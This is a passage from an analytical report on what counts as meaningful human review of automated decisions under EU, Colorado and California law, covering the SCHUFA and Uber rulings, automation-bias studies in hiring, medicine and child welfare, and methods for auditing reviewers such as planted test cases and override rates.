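The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In this case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as a decision, because the woman would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could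 give.

Under the ruling, the score's influence matters more than whether a person issues the final decision. If a bank employee issues every refusal but almost always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision for the purposes of Article 22. Colorado's concept of material influence has a similar effect, but its threshold is much lower.

#### Uber and symbolic involvement

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in a case involving Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated the signs and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this.

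The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part amounted to much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not spoken to the drivers personally before deactivating them, and it had not explained what qualifications or knowledge its employees had. A company that relies on human involvement therefore has to be able to describe the reviewers and their work, not just name a department.

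#### Whether Article 22 has changed

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change Article 22 of the GDPR, and the amended Act confirms that, apart from two provisions, it does not affect the GDPR. However, according to the compliance website agentliability-eu, the Commission presented a separate package on 19 November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Commission proposed letting a company rely on Article 22's contract ground even if a person could have made the decision instead. We found no enacted change to Article 22, but a company that relies on this ground should check the current text.

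### A credit scoring system under both laws

A bank in Lyon buys a credit scoring system from a software company. A freelance translator who has never missed a payment applies for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The system learned mostly from borrowers with monthly salaries, so it treats her irregular income as a warning sign and scores her below the bank's cut-off.

The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. It exempts some listed systems from the high-risk class if they do only minor or preparatory work, but never a system that profiles individuals, as credit scoring systems do. The software company and the bank therefore have separate duties. Several of these duties come from other articles of the Act. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out those articles as amended.

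| | The software company (provider) | The bank (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | States in the instructions that scores are less reliable for irregular incomes | Trains its credit officers to recognise these applications |
| Reading the score | Shows what the score predicts and which factors lowered it | Checks that officers can explain a score |
| Overruling it | Builds a way to disregard or reverse a score | Gives officers authority to lend despite a low score |
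| Stopping it | Builds a way to suspend scoring safely | Decides who may do so and how loans continue meanwhile |
| Records | Makes the system log events automatically | Keeps the logs with its financial services records |
| Before use | Assesses its own compliance and documents it | Assesses the effect on fundamental rights, including how oversight will work |
| The applicant | Has no duty to notify her under Article 26 | Tells her it uses the system, and explains its role in a refusal if she asks |

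For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. No outside body has to confirm before the sale that a credit officer can use the controls, so the bank should try them on real applications before it signs the contract.

The Act treats a bank as having fulfilled the duty to monitor the system if the bank complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This concession does not include the duty to assign competent people, so the bank still has to staff its oversight.

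#### How many officers the bank needs

Say the bank receives 300 applications a day and has two credit officers, each with seven hours for this work. If they look at every application, they have just under three minutes for each. Reading the translator's bank statements alone would take longer. If the system sends them only the 40 most unusual applications, they have 21 minutes for each, and the translator's would probably be among them because of her income.

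The second arrangement provides better oversight, and the AI Act permits it because measures only have to match the risk. But the software alone then decides the other 260 applications, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to every refusal among them. The bank must be able to show that automated decisions are necessary for the loan contract or rely on another ground, and it must let applicants bring in a person. If it fails to meet these requirements, it breaks the GDPR even if its oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is exemplary.

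The first arrangement doesn't clearly avoid Article 22 either. An officer with three minutes will tend to follow the score, and after the Uber ruling the bank would struggle to present this as real involvement. If the software company calculates the scores itself and the bank refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, SCHUFA suggests that the company is making automated decisions of its own.

EU consumer credit law makes the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR less important for lenders. Directive 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review, even if a loan officer saw the application first. This right is also more urgent for lenders than the AI Act's duties, which are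 still a year away.

#### Systems already on the market

The bank's scoring system may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties for some time. The Act has a grace period for any type and model of system that was lawfully on the market before the duties begin. According to the 2026 regulation, the grace period also covers further units of the same model as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change in design ends it. Credit models need regular retraining as the economy changes, and it is unclear when retraining counts as a significant change. A bank that wants oversight controls before the duties apply to its system should put them in its contract.

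### Whether authorities can enforce Article 14

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much of this an authority could enforce. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the Polish legal publication *In Principle*, finds the Act clear in its aims but much less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. They also question whether the law should require mere awareness of the bias when it could regulate the risk directly.

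Awareness is hard to disprove, since a careful credit officer and one who defers to the software may record the same refusals. The provider can show the on-screen warning, and the bank can show the officer's training certificate. To prove a violation, an authority would need to know what the officer was thinking or have a set of cases with known correct answers.

VDE reads Article 14 more confidently, as a mandatory risk control that gives providers concrete design and information duties and gives deployers operational duties. It expects the European standard to turn these duties into engineering and governance measures. On this view, the article works like other product safety law, in which standards supply the detail for broad requirements. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a system has a stop function, whether an officer can reverse a score and whether the instructions mention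 irregular incomes. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), penalties reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion would risk a fine of up to €60 million.

VDE's position is convincing for the controls and the documents, but less so for the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), which is the main subject of the sceptics' objections. A 2025 position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describes the choice authorities face between checklists, which are cheap but may lead them to approve oversight that doesn't work, and experiments on whether overseers catch errors, which take far more money and time. Experimental results also depend on the setting. Officers who do well with 40 applications a day may do badly with 300, so an authority might learn little about a particular bank from a provider's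 test.

An authority could reasonably begin with checklists and save experiments for the systems that can do the most harm. It could also use Article 26 more than one might expect from the debate about Article 14. For example, an inspector can ask for the staff rota and calculate how much time two officers have for each of 300 loan applications a day. This helps show whether they can oversee that many, without the inspector having to prove what they were thinking.

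The translator in Lyon has little control over this oversight. She can complain to the authority that supervises the system, but Article 14 gives her no personal right to a competent overseer. Under the GDPR she can go to court herself, as the Uber drivers did, and the bank would have to show what its credit officer contributed to the refusal.

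## How well reviewers catch a system's errors

A bank credit officer's review of a refusal is useful only if she notices when the credit score is wrong. The legal definitions of review and oversight depend on this because they give a person authority and rely on her to use it in the right cases. Researchers have found that people sometimes follow wrong advice from software, which is called automation bias, and sometimes reject good advice because they distrust software even when it is accurate, which is called algorithm aversion.

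### Screening job applicants and borrowers

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI in hiring said they reject no applicants without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested what that review achieves. They recruited 528 people online in the United States and had each screen résumés over several rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read about a job and five candidates, then chose three to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

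Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no recommendations or balanced ones. When the simulated AI recommended candidates of only one race for high-status jobs, participants favoured that race about 90% of the time. The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on that of real language models. In this test, the simulated AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

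The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the software did not reject a better candidate. They missed the software's bias, a pattern that is hard to see in five résumés. The study therefore shows that reviewers repeat a system's bias, but not that they would overlook a factual mistake in someone's file. Inattention was also a problem, since participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended, in 345 of 2,300 rounds.

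In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well on it.

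The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and the generic AI led its users to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet they did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so the researchers describe the result as algorithm aversion.

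The two studies found that people follow software's recommendations to different degrees, and the studies' designs may explain much of the difference. Wilson's participants chose between equally good candidates with little to go on except the recommendation. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and they had stated their own preferences beforehand. But neither group filtered out the software's bias. A low rate of agreement with the software therefore does not prove good oversight, because a reviewer can reject much of its advice and still be influenced by its bias.

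### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical studies can measure errors more directly because each case has a correct answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions.

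Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice on some cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

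| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. A reviewer who often overrules an accurate system may therefore make its decisions worse.

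One trial with real patients is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. The two sets were barely distinguishable in a statistical test, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison did not test how they would respond to a wrong assessment.

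### Reviewers at work in public agencies

Experiments may not show how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, or on theory alone. Field studies avoid artificial tasks, but researchers seldom know which of an agency's outputs were wrong.

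Staff on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of future harm to the child. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the county let researchers study what happened. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with the correct ones.

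The staff caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that the staff had noticed real problems.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The county's software marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. They sent 66% of all marked calls for investigation, and still sent 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. The tenant in Denver faces this kind of mistake, because her score makes her look riskier than she is.

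De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were often correct where the score was wrong. They also had time to do this and had learned the job before the software was introduced. The study cannot separate these causes, and it does not show whether staff hired later would do as well.

*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes software that Polish job centres had used since 2014 to sort unemployed people. Clerks interviewed each person using a computer, the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles. Clerks could change the profile but almost never did. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, about a third of unemployed people landed in a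 profile that shut them out of most programmes, and they could not appeal.

Later research found that clerks' excessive trust in the computer was only part of the explanation. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, identifies four influences on clerks' oversight: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. A clerk whose office bought the software to save time has reason not to reopen its results, even if she doubts them. Legal rules about a reviewer's job may therefore matter more than rules about her state of mind.

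### What a law could require

#### Training

Colorado and the EU both require reviewers to have training, but the evidence that training helps them catch errors is weak. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done worse without it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) cites older research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it.

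Experience helped the radiologists considerably, but Wilson and colleagues found that people with hiring experience followed biased advice as much as anyone else. This may be because an experienced radiologist can see the answer in the image, while a recruiter choosing between equally strong résumés has nothing to check the advice against.

The content of training probably matters more than the number of hours. Allegheny's staff had practised deciding without a score, and a company could give new reviewers the same practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases the system is known to get wrong. It also says that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career, which training cannot ensure.

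#### Warnings about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's study suggests that awareness alone achieves little. The researchers told professionals using the generic AI, which was discriminatory, that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those using the fair AI that relying on it would not. Both groups relied on their system equally. The study did not test the generic AI without a warning, so the warning may have had a small benefit.

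Scepticism about a particular system does not stop it from influencing people either. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants who rated the recommendations as poor still changed their choices. When the software favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than when they had no advice.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, a five-minute sorting task that measures unconscious links between race and status, and their choices then moved about 13% away from common stereotypes. But the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant, and the researchers do not report that these participants followed the software any less. The test may make people less biased without making them better at supervising a biased system.

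#### Explanations

Studies conflict more about explanations than about any other remedy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
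|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points higher, not statistically significant | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with reasons | 2.5 points higher, not statistically significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

The figures support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the software's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of the advantage of seeing the reasoning may have come from better advice, since the software was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where the software did equally well in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The result for the list of possible diagnoses is clearer and shows that an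 explanation that looks thorough can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Other studies are less encouraging. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report that people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays of an AI agent's steps. A new design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely changed their accuracy.

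Allegheny's software gave no explanation, and the researchers there could not say whether one would have exposed the fault or discouraged staff from opening the records. This suggests judging the information that Colorado requires reviewers to have by whether it leads them to check the underlying records. For example, telling a property manager that a score draws on court records is useful if she then pulls the court file, but it makes her review worse if she reads "previous eviction" on the screen and looks no further.

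#### Time per case

No law sets a minimum review time, and the experiments do not establish one. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant four minutes, so they could not measure whether more time would have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on software.

More time alone is not enough for reviewers to catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, far longer than most recruiters spend on a résumé, and wrong advice still misled them. People also defer more as the output becomes harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer would probably help the tenant more by spending five minutes with the court file than twenty minutes with only her score.

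A minimum review time would still have some value. It cannot make a reviewer think, but it would prevent employers from allowing only thirty seconds for each application, which makes checking impossible.

#### Deciding before seeing the output

Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion is one of the more promising remedies. Green, who is sceptical of most others, accepts that it can improve the result.

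*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy well above the baseline when the model was right, but did not help them when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

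This evidence favours Standard 1 of Colorado's August draft over Standard 2, which the interim draft adopted. Standard 1 gave weight to a judgment recorded before the output was available.

The method is harder to use on appeal because the reviewer already knows that the employer rejected the applicant. The employer could still hide the score and the first reviewer's notes until the second reviewer has read the evidence and written down her view. She would then look at the output, as California requires, and explain any difference between it and her view. This takes longer, and she may still abandon a sound first judgment when she sees a score that indicates high confidence.

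#### Review by a second person

Direct evidence on second reviewers is scarce. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval only to close calls the software had marked, which protected against careless overrides but also made the software's mistakes harder to correct. Staff still closed about a third of the marked calls, so the rule did not stop them from using their judgment. The study does not show how many more mistakes they would have corrected without the rule.

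A second reviewer helps most if she works independently. The inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating in about 80% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. If two of them worked independently, both would be wrong in about 64% of those cases, a modest improvement for twice the labour. If both see the same suggestion, they will tend to be wrong about the same cases, and the improvement will be smaller. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches would therefore protect people better if neither reviewer saw the software's confidence score first.

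### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on this kind of evidence, he concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Because lawmakers assume that they can, he argues, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt systems that they should have improved or rejected.

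Green's argument about legitimacy is that an agency that does not trust an algorithm to decide alone has found a problem with the algorithm, and that adding a reviewer answers the public's objection without fixing the problem. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be good enough for that role if it does.

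The reviewer also becomes a convenient person to blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them the system.

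Green proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable, the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes, and the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. If it plans to rely on reviewers, it would also need experiments showing that they can do the job, first with ordinary people and then with its own staff. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Green does not want to remove people and let software decide.

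Green complained that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. Colorado and California have since written detailed definitions, but these rely on much the same elements that he doubted: the reviewer's authority to override the system, understanding of its output, and attention to other information. Colorado has also moved away from his proposal by dropping impact assessments.

His proposal would be difficult to apply to private companies. A city council can hold a public vote on an agency's software, but no equivalent body approves a landlord's screening service. A legislature could still adopt the first stage and require developers, before selling a system, to test whether typical users catch its errors. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine argue for mandatory oversight tests under the EU AI Act.

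### What a reviewer can still add

The strongest evidence against reviewers comes from people who judged predictions with little to check them against. Someone who reviews a contested decision often has an easier task. The tenant in Denver asks the property manager only to check a date of birth, not to predict her rent payments better than the software can. Allegheny's staff succeeded in similar conditions because they had facts that the score didn't reflect.

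Green doubts this kind of review too. He argues that it puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to request it, and that reviewers are generally bad at overriding software. The first objection is hard to answer and is a good reason not to let a right of appeal replace testing. The second is weaker when the applicant brings new evidence, because most of the research he relies on did not test reviewers given such evidence.

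Some decisions also have no answer that better software could find. In a study of credit lending, HIIG concluded that ambiguous cases require human judgment. A bank might have to decide whether to count a year of missed payments against a borrower who was ill at the time. Green would agree that such decisions need a person, but he would ask why the bank lets an algorithm shape them at all.

Human review can also be defended as a matter of fairness, whatever its effect on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment and the absence of bias. On this view, a tenant who loses her home is owed an answer from someone who has listened to her and can be held responsible for the result, even if an automated system would make fewer errors. But this argument supports review only if what the tenant says could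 change the reviewer's mind. If the property manager always confirms the system's score, the tenant spends time and hope on a hearing that cannot help her, and the landlord can tell critics that a person looked at the case.

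## Checking that a review was real

A landlord can truthfully say that a person looked at a case even if the review could never have helped the tenant. An investigator checking whether it could have helped arrives weeks or months later, so she has to rely on what the landlord recorded at the time.

In Colorado, these records can also affect whether the ADMT Act applies. The law firm ZwillGen suggests that a company might fall outside the Act if someone reviews every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgment, but the company would have to prove this. In one example from the rules adopted in November, as Staney describes them, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The state presumes that the score influenced her, but she can rebut the presumption with evidence of her own review. Under the rules, it also matters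 whether she had "the time reasonably necessary" for that review, which neither version of the test in the August notice mentioned.

### What the definitions require and what records can prove

The laws of Colorado, California and the EU share some elements of a real review and differ on others.

| Element | Colorado ADMT Act | California ADMT rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Can make or change the decision | Has authority, and can override or reverse an output |
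| Training | Trained to conduct the review | None required, but must know how to interpret and use the output | Has the necessary competence and training |
| Information about the system | Intended use, limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors | Enough to interpret the output | Capacities and limitations, and enough to interpret the output |
| Primary evidence | Considers what is relevant and available | Analyses other relevant information and, on appeal, what the person sends | Not required |
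| Independence from the first decision | Not in the statute; the August draft required it where feasible | Not required | Not required, except that two people must separately verify a biometric match |
| Not deferring | Does not default to the output | Must analyse the output | Can remain aware of automation bias |

A company can keep a record for each element, but every record leaves something unproved.

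| Element | Record that would support it | What the record leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A written delegation, software permissions and earlier overrides that stood | Whether her manager discourages her from using it |
| Training | The syllabus and her test results | Whether she applied it to this case |
| Information about the system | The developer's documents and a log of when she opened them | Whether she understood them |
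| Primary evidence | A log of the files she opened | Whether she read them or gave them any weight |
| Independence from the first decision | Names, reporting lines and the time she first saw the earlier decision | Whether a colleague had told her the result |
| Not deferring | A judgment she entered before seeing the output, and her results on cases with known errors | What she was thinking in this case |

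These records are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. If the log shows that the property manager never opened the court file, she did not consider it, but if she did open it, she may have read every page or closed it at once.

Colorado's requirement that the reviewer not "default to the system output" is the hardest to prove because it concerns how the reviewer thinks, and a thoughtful refusal looks the same on file as a careless one. Written reasons help if they include something the reviewer could have learned only from the evidence, such as the date of birth in the eviction case. But the reviewer could still have decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. An investigator can seldom rule this out from a single case, but can look across many cases for patterns in how the reviewer responds to the software, including when it is wrong.

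### Measuring reviewers

#### Time per case

A reviewer who handles 600 cases in a seven-hour day has an average of 42 seconds for each. If a court file takes five minutes to read, she cannot have read the file in every case. An investigator can establish this without knowing her state of mind.

Average review time can still make a sensible reviewer look careless if she spends 15 seconds on each of 570 routine approvals and more than nine minutes on each of the other 30 cases. An investigator should therefore ask for the time spent on each refusal. But a long time proves little, because it may include time the reviewer spent answering email. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes for each case, and wrong advice still misled them.

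An employer can record review times at little cost if its case software already stores when each user opens and closes a file. Giving reviewers more time costs more because it requires more staff. At two minutes each, 600 cases take 20 hours, so the employer would need three reviewers instead of one. An employer could get around a two-minute minimum by letting its reviewer keep several files open at once. A log would show the overlapping cases, but it would not show whether a reviewer with only one file open was reading it.

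#### Override rate

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. If a system produces 10,000 outputs and 200 are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches half of the errors and changes nothing else has an override rate of 1%. A careless reviewer who overrides 1% of the outputs at random, without reading any, has the same rate.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
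|---|---|---|
| Outputs changed | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | About 2 |
| Correct outputs made wrong | 0 | About 98 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 100 | About 296 |

A regulator who sees only the override rate cannot tell a careless reviewer from a careful one who overrides the software equally often, even when the careless reviewer ends up with more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone.

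The override rate also changes when the software does. If the developer reduces the errors from 200 to 40, a reviewer who still catches half of them makes 20 changes. Her override rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, although she works as well as before. A careful reviewer can also have a rate of zero when the sample is small. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors.

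A company can count overrides with little effort, but it can also easily manipulate the count. An employer could set a quota for overrides, or tell reviewers to make small changes that don't help anyone, such as moving an applicant from 60th place to 58th when only ten get interviews. The company has to check a sample of overrides against the evidence to learn whether they were right. It also has to check a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, because any errors they missed will be among those outputs.

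#### Planted test cases

A company can test a reviewer by planting a case with a known wrong output in her queue and seeing whether she catches it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A landlord could make a test case from an old file in which a court record turned out to belong to someone else, changing the names and leaving the wrong score in place.

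If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%. But with only 50 cases, the 95% interval for her true rate runs from about 67% to 89%, so the company could not conclude that she is better than a colleague who caught 36.

The company needs roughly 250 planted cases to bring the margin of error down to about five points either way. If it plants six among each day's 600, it will have 50 after nine working days and 250 after about two months. At 42 seconds each, the 250 cases take the reviewer less than three hours. Writing them takes more work, because someone who knows the subject has to make each file convincing. The company must also remove the planted cases before its software sends anyone a letter.

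A reviewer who rejects every output would catch all 50 errors, so the company also has to measure how often she rejects outputs that it knows are correct. Companies can game the test by planting only obvious errors or by warning reviewers before a test. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test files, for example because invented tenants have no earlier correspondence.

Even an honest test covers only the kinds of error that the company already knows about. It is poorly suited to detecting bias, which may be visible only across hundreds of decisions. It also needs many cases. A landlord who reviews one contested refusal a week would need almost a year to collect 50 results, even if every case were a test. Developers or trade associations could write shared sets of cases for small deployers, but reviewers would then know they were being tested and would probably be more careful than usual.

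#### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of cases again without seeing the software's output or the original reviewer's decision. Because the cases are real, this method can find errors that nobody thought to plant. It also takes a lot of staff time. If a company samples 5% of 600 daily cases and each takes five minutes, the reviews add two and a half hours of work a day.

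Companies can easily overestimate what a high rate of agreement shows. If two people each approve 90% of applicants at random, without reading anything, they will agree about 82% of the time. Reviewers may also agree because the same court file is missing from both their screens. Disagreement can be just as ambiguous, since two competent people may reach different decisions about a borderline applicant.

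The most useful cases are those in which the original reviewer accepted the AI's output and a second reviewer, who never saw that output, decided differently. Someone should recheck the evidence in these cases to establish who was right. A company could avoid unwelcome results by sampling only simple files or by choosing a second reviewer who knows how the first usually decides. Selecting files at random solves the sampling problem, and choosing a second reviewer from another office makes the original decision harder to guess.

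#### Comparing initial and final judgments

The most direct way to test whether a reviewer defers to a tool is to have her record her own judgment before she sees the tool's output and a final decision afterward. Under Standard 1, the Colorado Department of Law would have accepted such an initial judgment as evidence that a tool did not influence a decision.

Suppose a reviewer does this for 200 cases, initially disagrees with the software in 30, and then changes her mind in 28 of those. The output clearly has a strong effect on her, but she may have been right to change her mind, since the output could reflect a debt she had overlooked. The comparison is therefore more informative when the company knows the correct answer. If the reviewer judges a planted case correctly, sees a wrong output and switches to it, she has probably deferred to the software.

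This method requires software that hides the score until the reviewer has entered her view. An extra minute on each of 600 daily cases would add ten hours of work, so most companies would use the method only on a sample. Reviewers can defeat it by always entering "undecided", guessing the score or looking it up in another system. If a company rewards consistency, reviewers will stick to poor initial judgments even when the output gives them a good reason to reconsider.

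### Whether a reversal proves that a review was meaningful

Under the much simpler test in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an override that results in "a full reversal of the original decision indicates that human review ...".

This does little harm in a single case, since a tenant who gets her lease back is unlikely to complain that the manager read her file too quickly. The word "indicates" also leaves room for other evidence. But a company could use its reversals to defend all its other reviews.

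The override example shows why this would be a mistake. If the careless reviewer's 100 random changes were all full reversals, each would count as a meaningful review, although about 98 of them would be wrong. A property manager who compares the dates of birth, finds that the eviction case does concern the tenant and confirms the refusal has reviewed the decision properly without reversing anything. The test also excludes partial changes, which the statute allows. For example, a manager might read a tenant's references and reduce the deposit from $2,500 to $1,500, which clearly benefits the tenant but is not a full reversal.

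A company could also choose which cases to reverse. Suppose a landlord receives 100 requests for review, grants the 20 from tenants who mention a lawyer and confirms the other 80 without opening them. The 20 full reversals are no evidence that he reviewed the other 80 requests. A high reversal rate may also point to problems with the original decisions. If reviewers who read the evidence overturn 60 of 100 contested refusals, the reviews are probably working, but the software or the people who first relied on it probably made many mistakes.

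The same draft has a better general test, under which a review is meaningful if it "could change" the adverse outcome. When a reviewer has upheld a refusal, an investigator can apply this test by asking whether the reviewer had the authority and evidence to decide differently. It would also help to know whether she had ever done so on similar facts.

The sentence about reversals may have been cut in later drafts. Staney's account of the adopted rule on human review mentions its deadlines and its ban on AI assistance but not this sentence. Deployers should check the adopted text before citing a reversal as evidence.

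A similar idea does appear in the adopted rules on whether a tool influenced a decision. According to Staney, an employer may offer evidence that it "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output". This is reasonable evidence about that decision but would be weak evidence about others, because an employer could disagree with its software on a few unimportant cases and follow it on the rest.

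### Records that Colorado deployers must keep

Colorado law requires deployers to keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after a consequential decision. If the landlord refuses the tenant on 1 March 2027, he must keep them until at least 1 March 2030. The statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes. An investigator could use these to tell which version of the software scored the tenant and whether the developer later fixed a fault, but not what the property manager did when she reviewed the refusal.

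The Colorado Department of Law's August draft filled this gap. For each meaningful human review, the deployer would have to keep a record showing:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training;
- timestamps for the review;
- the primary evidence available to her, including what the person sent;
- her access to the system's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors;
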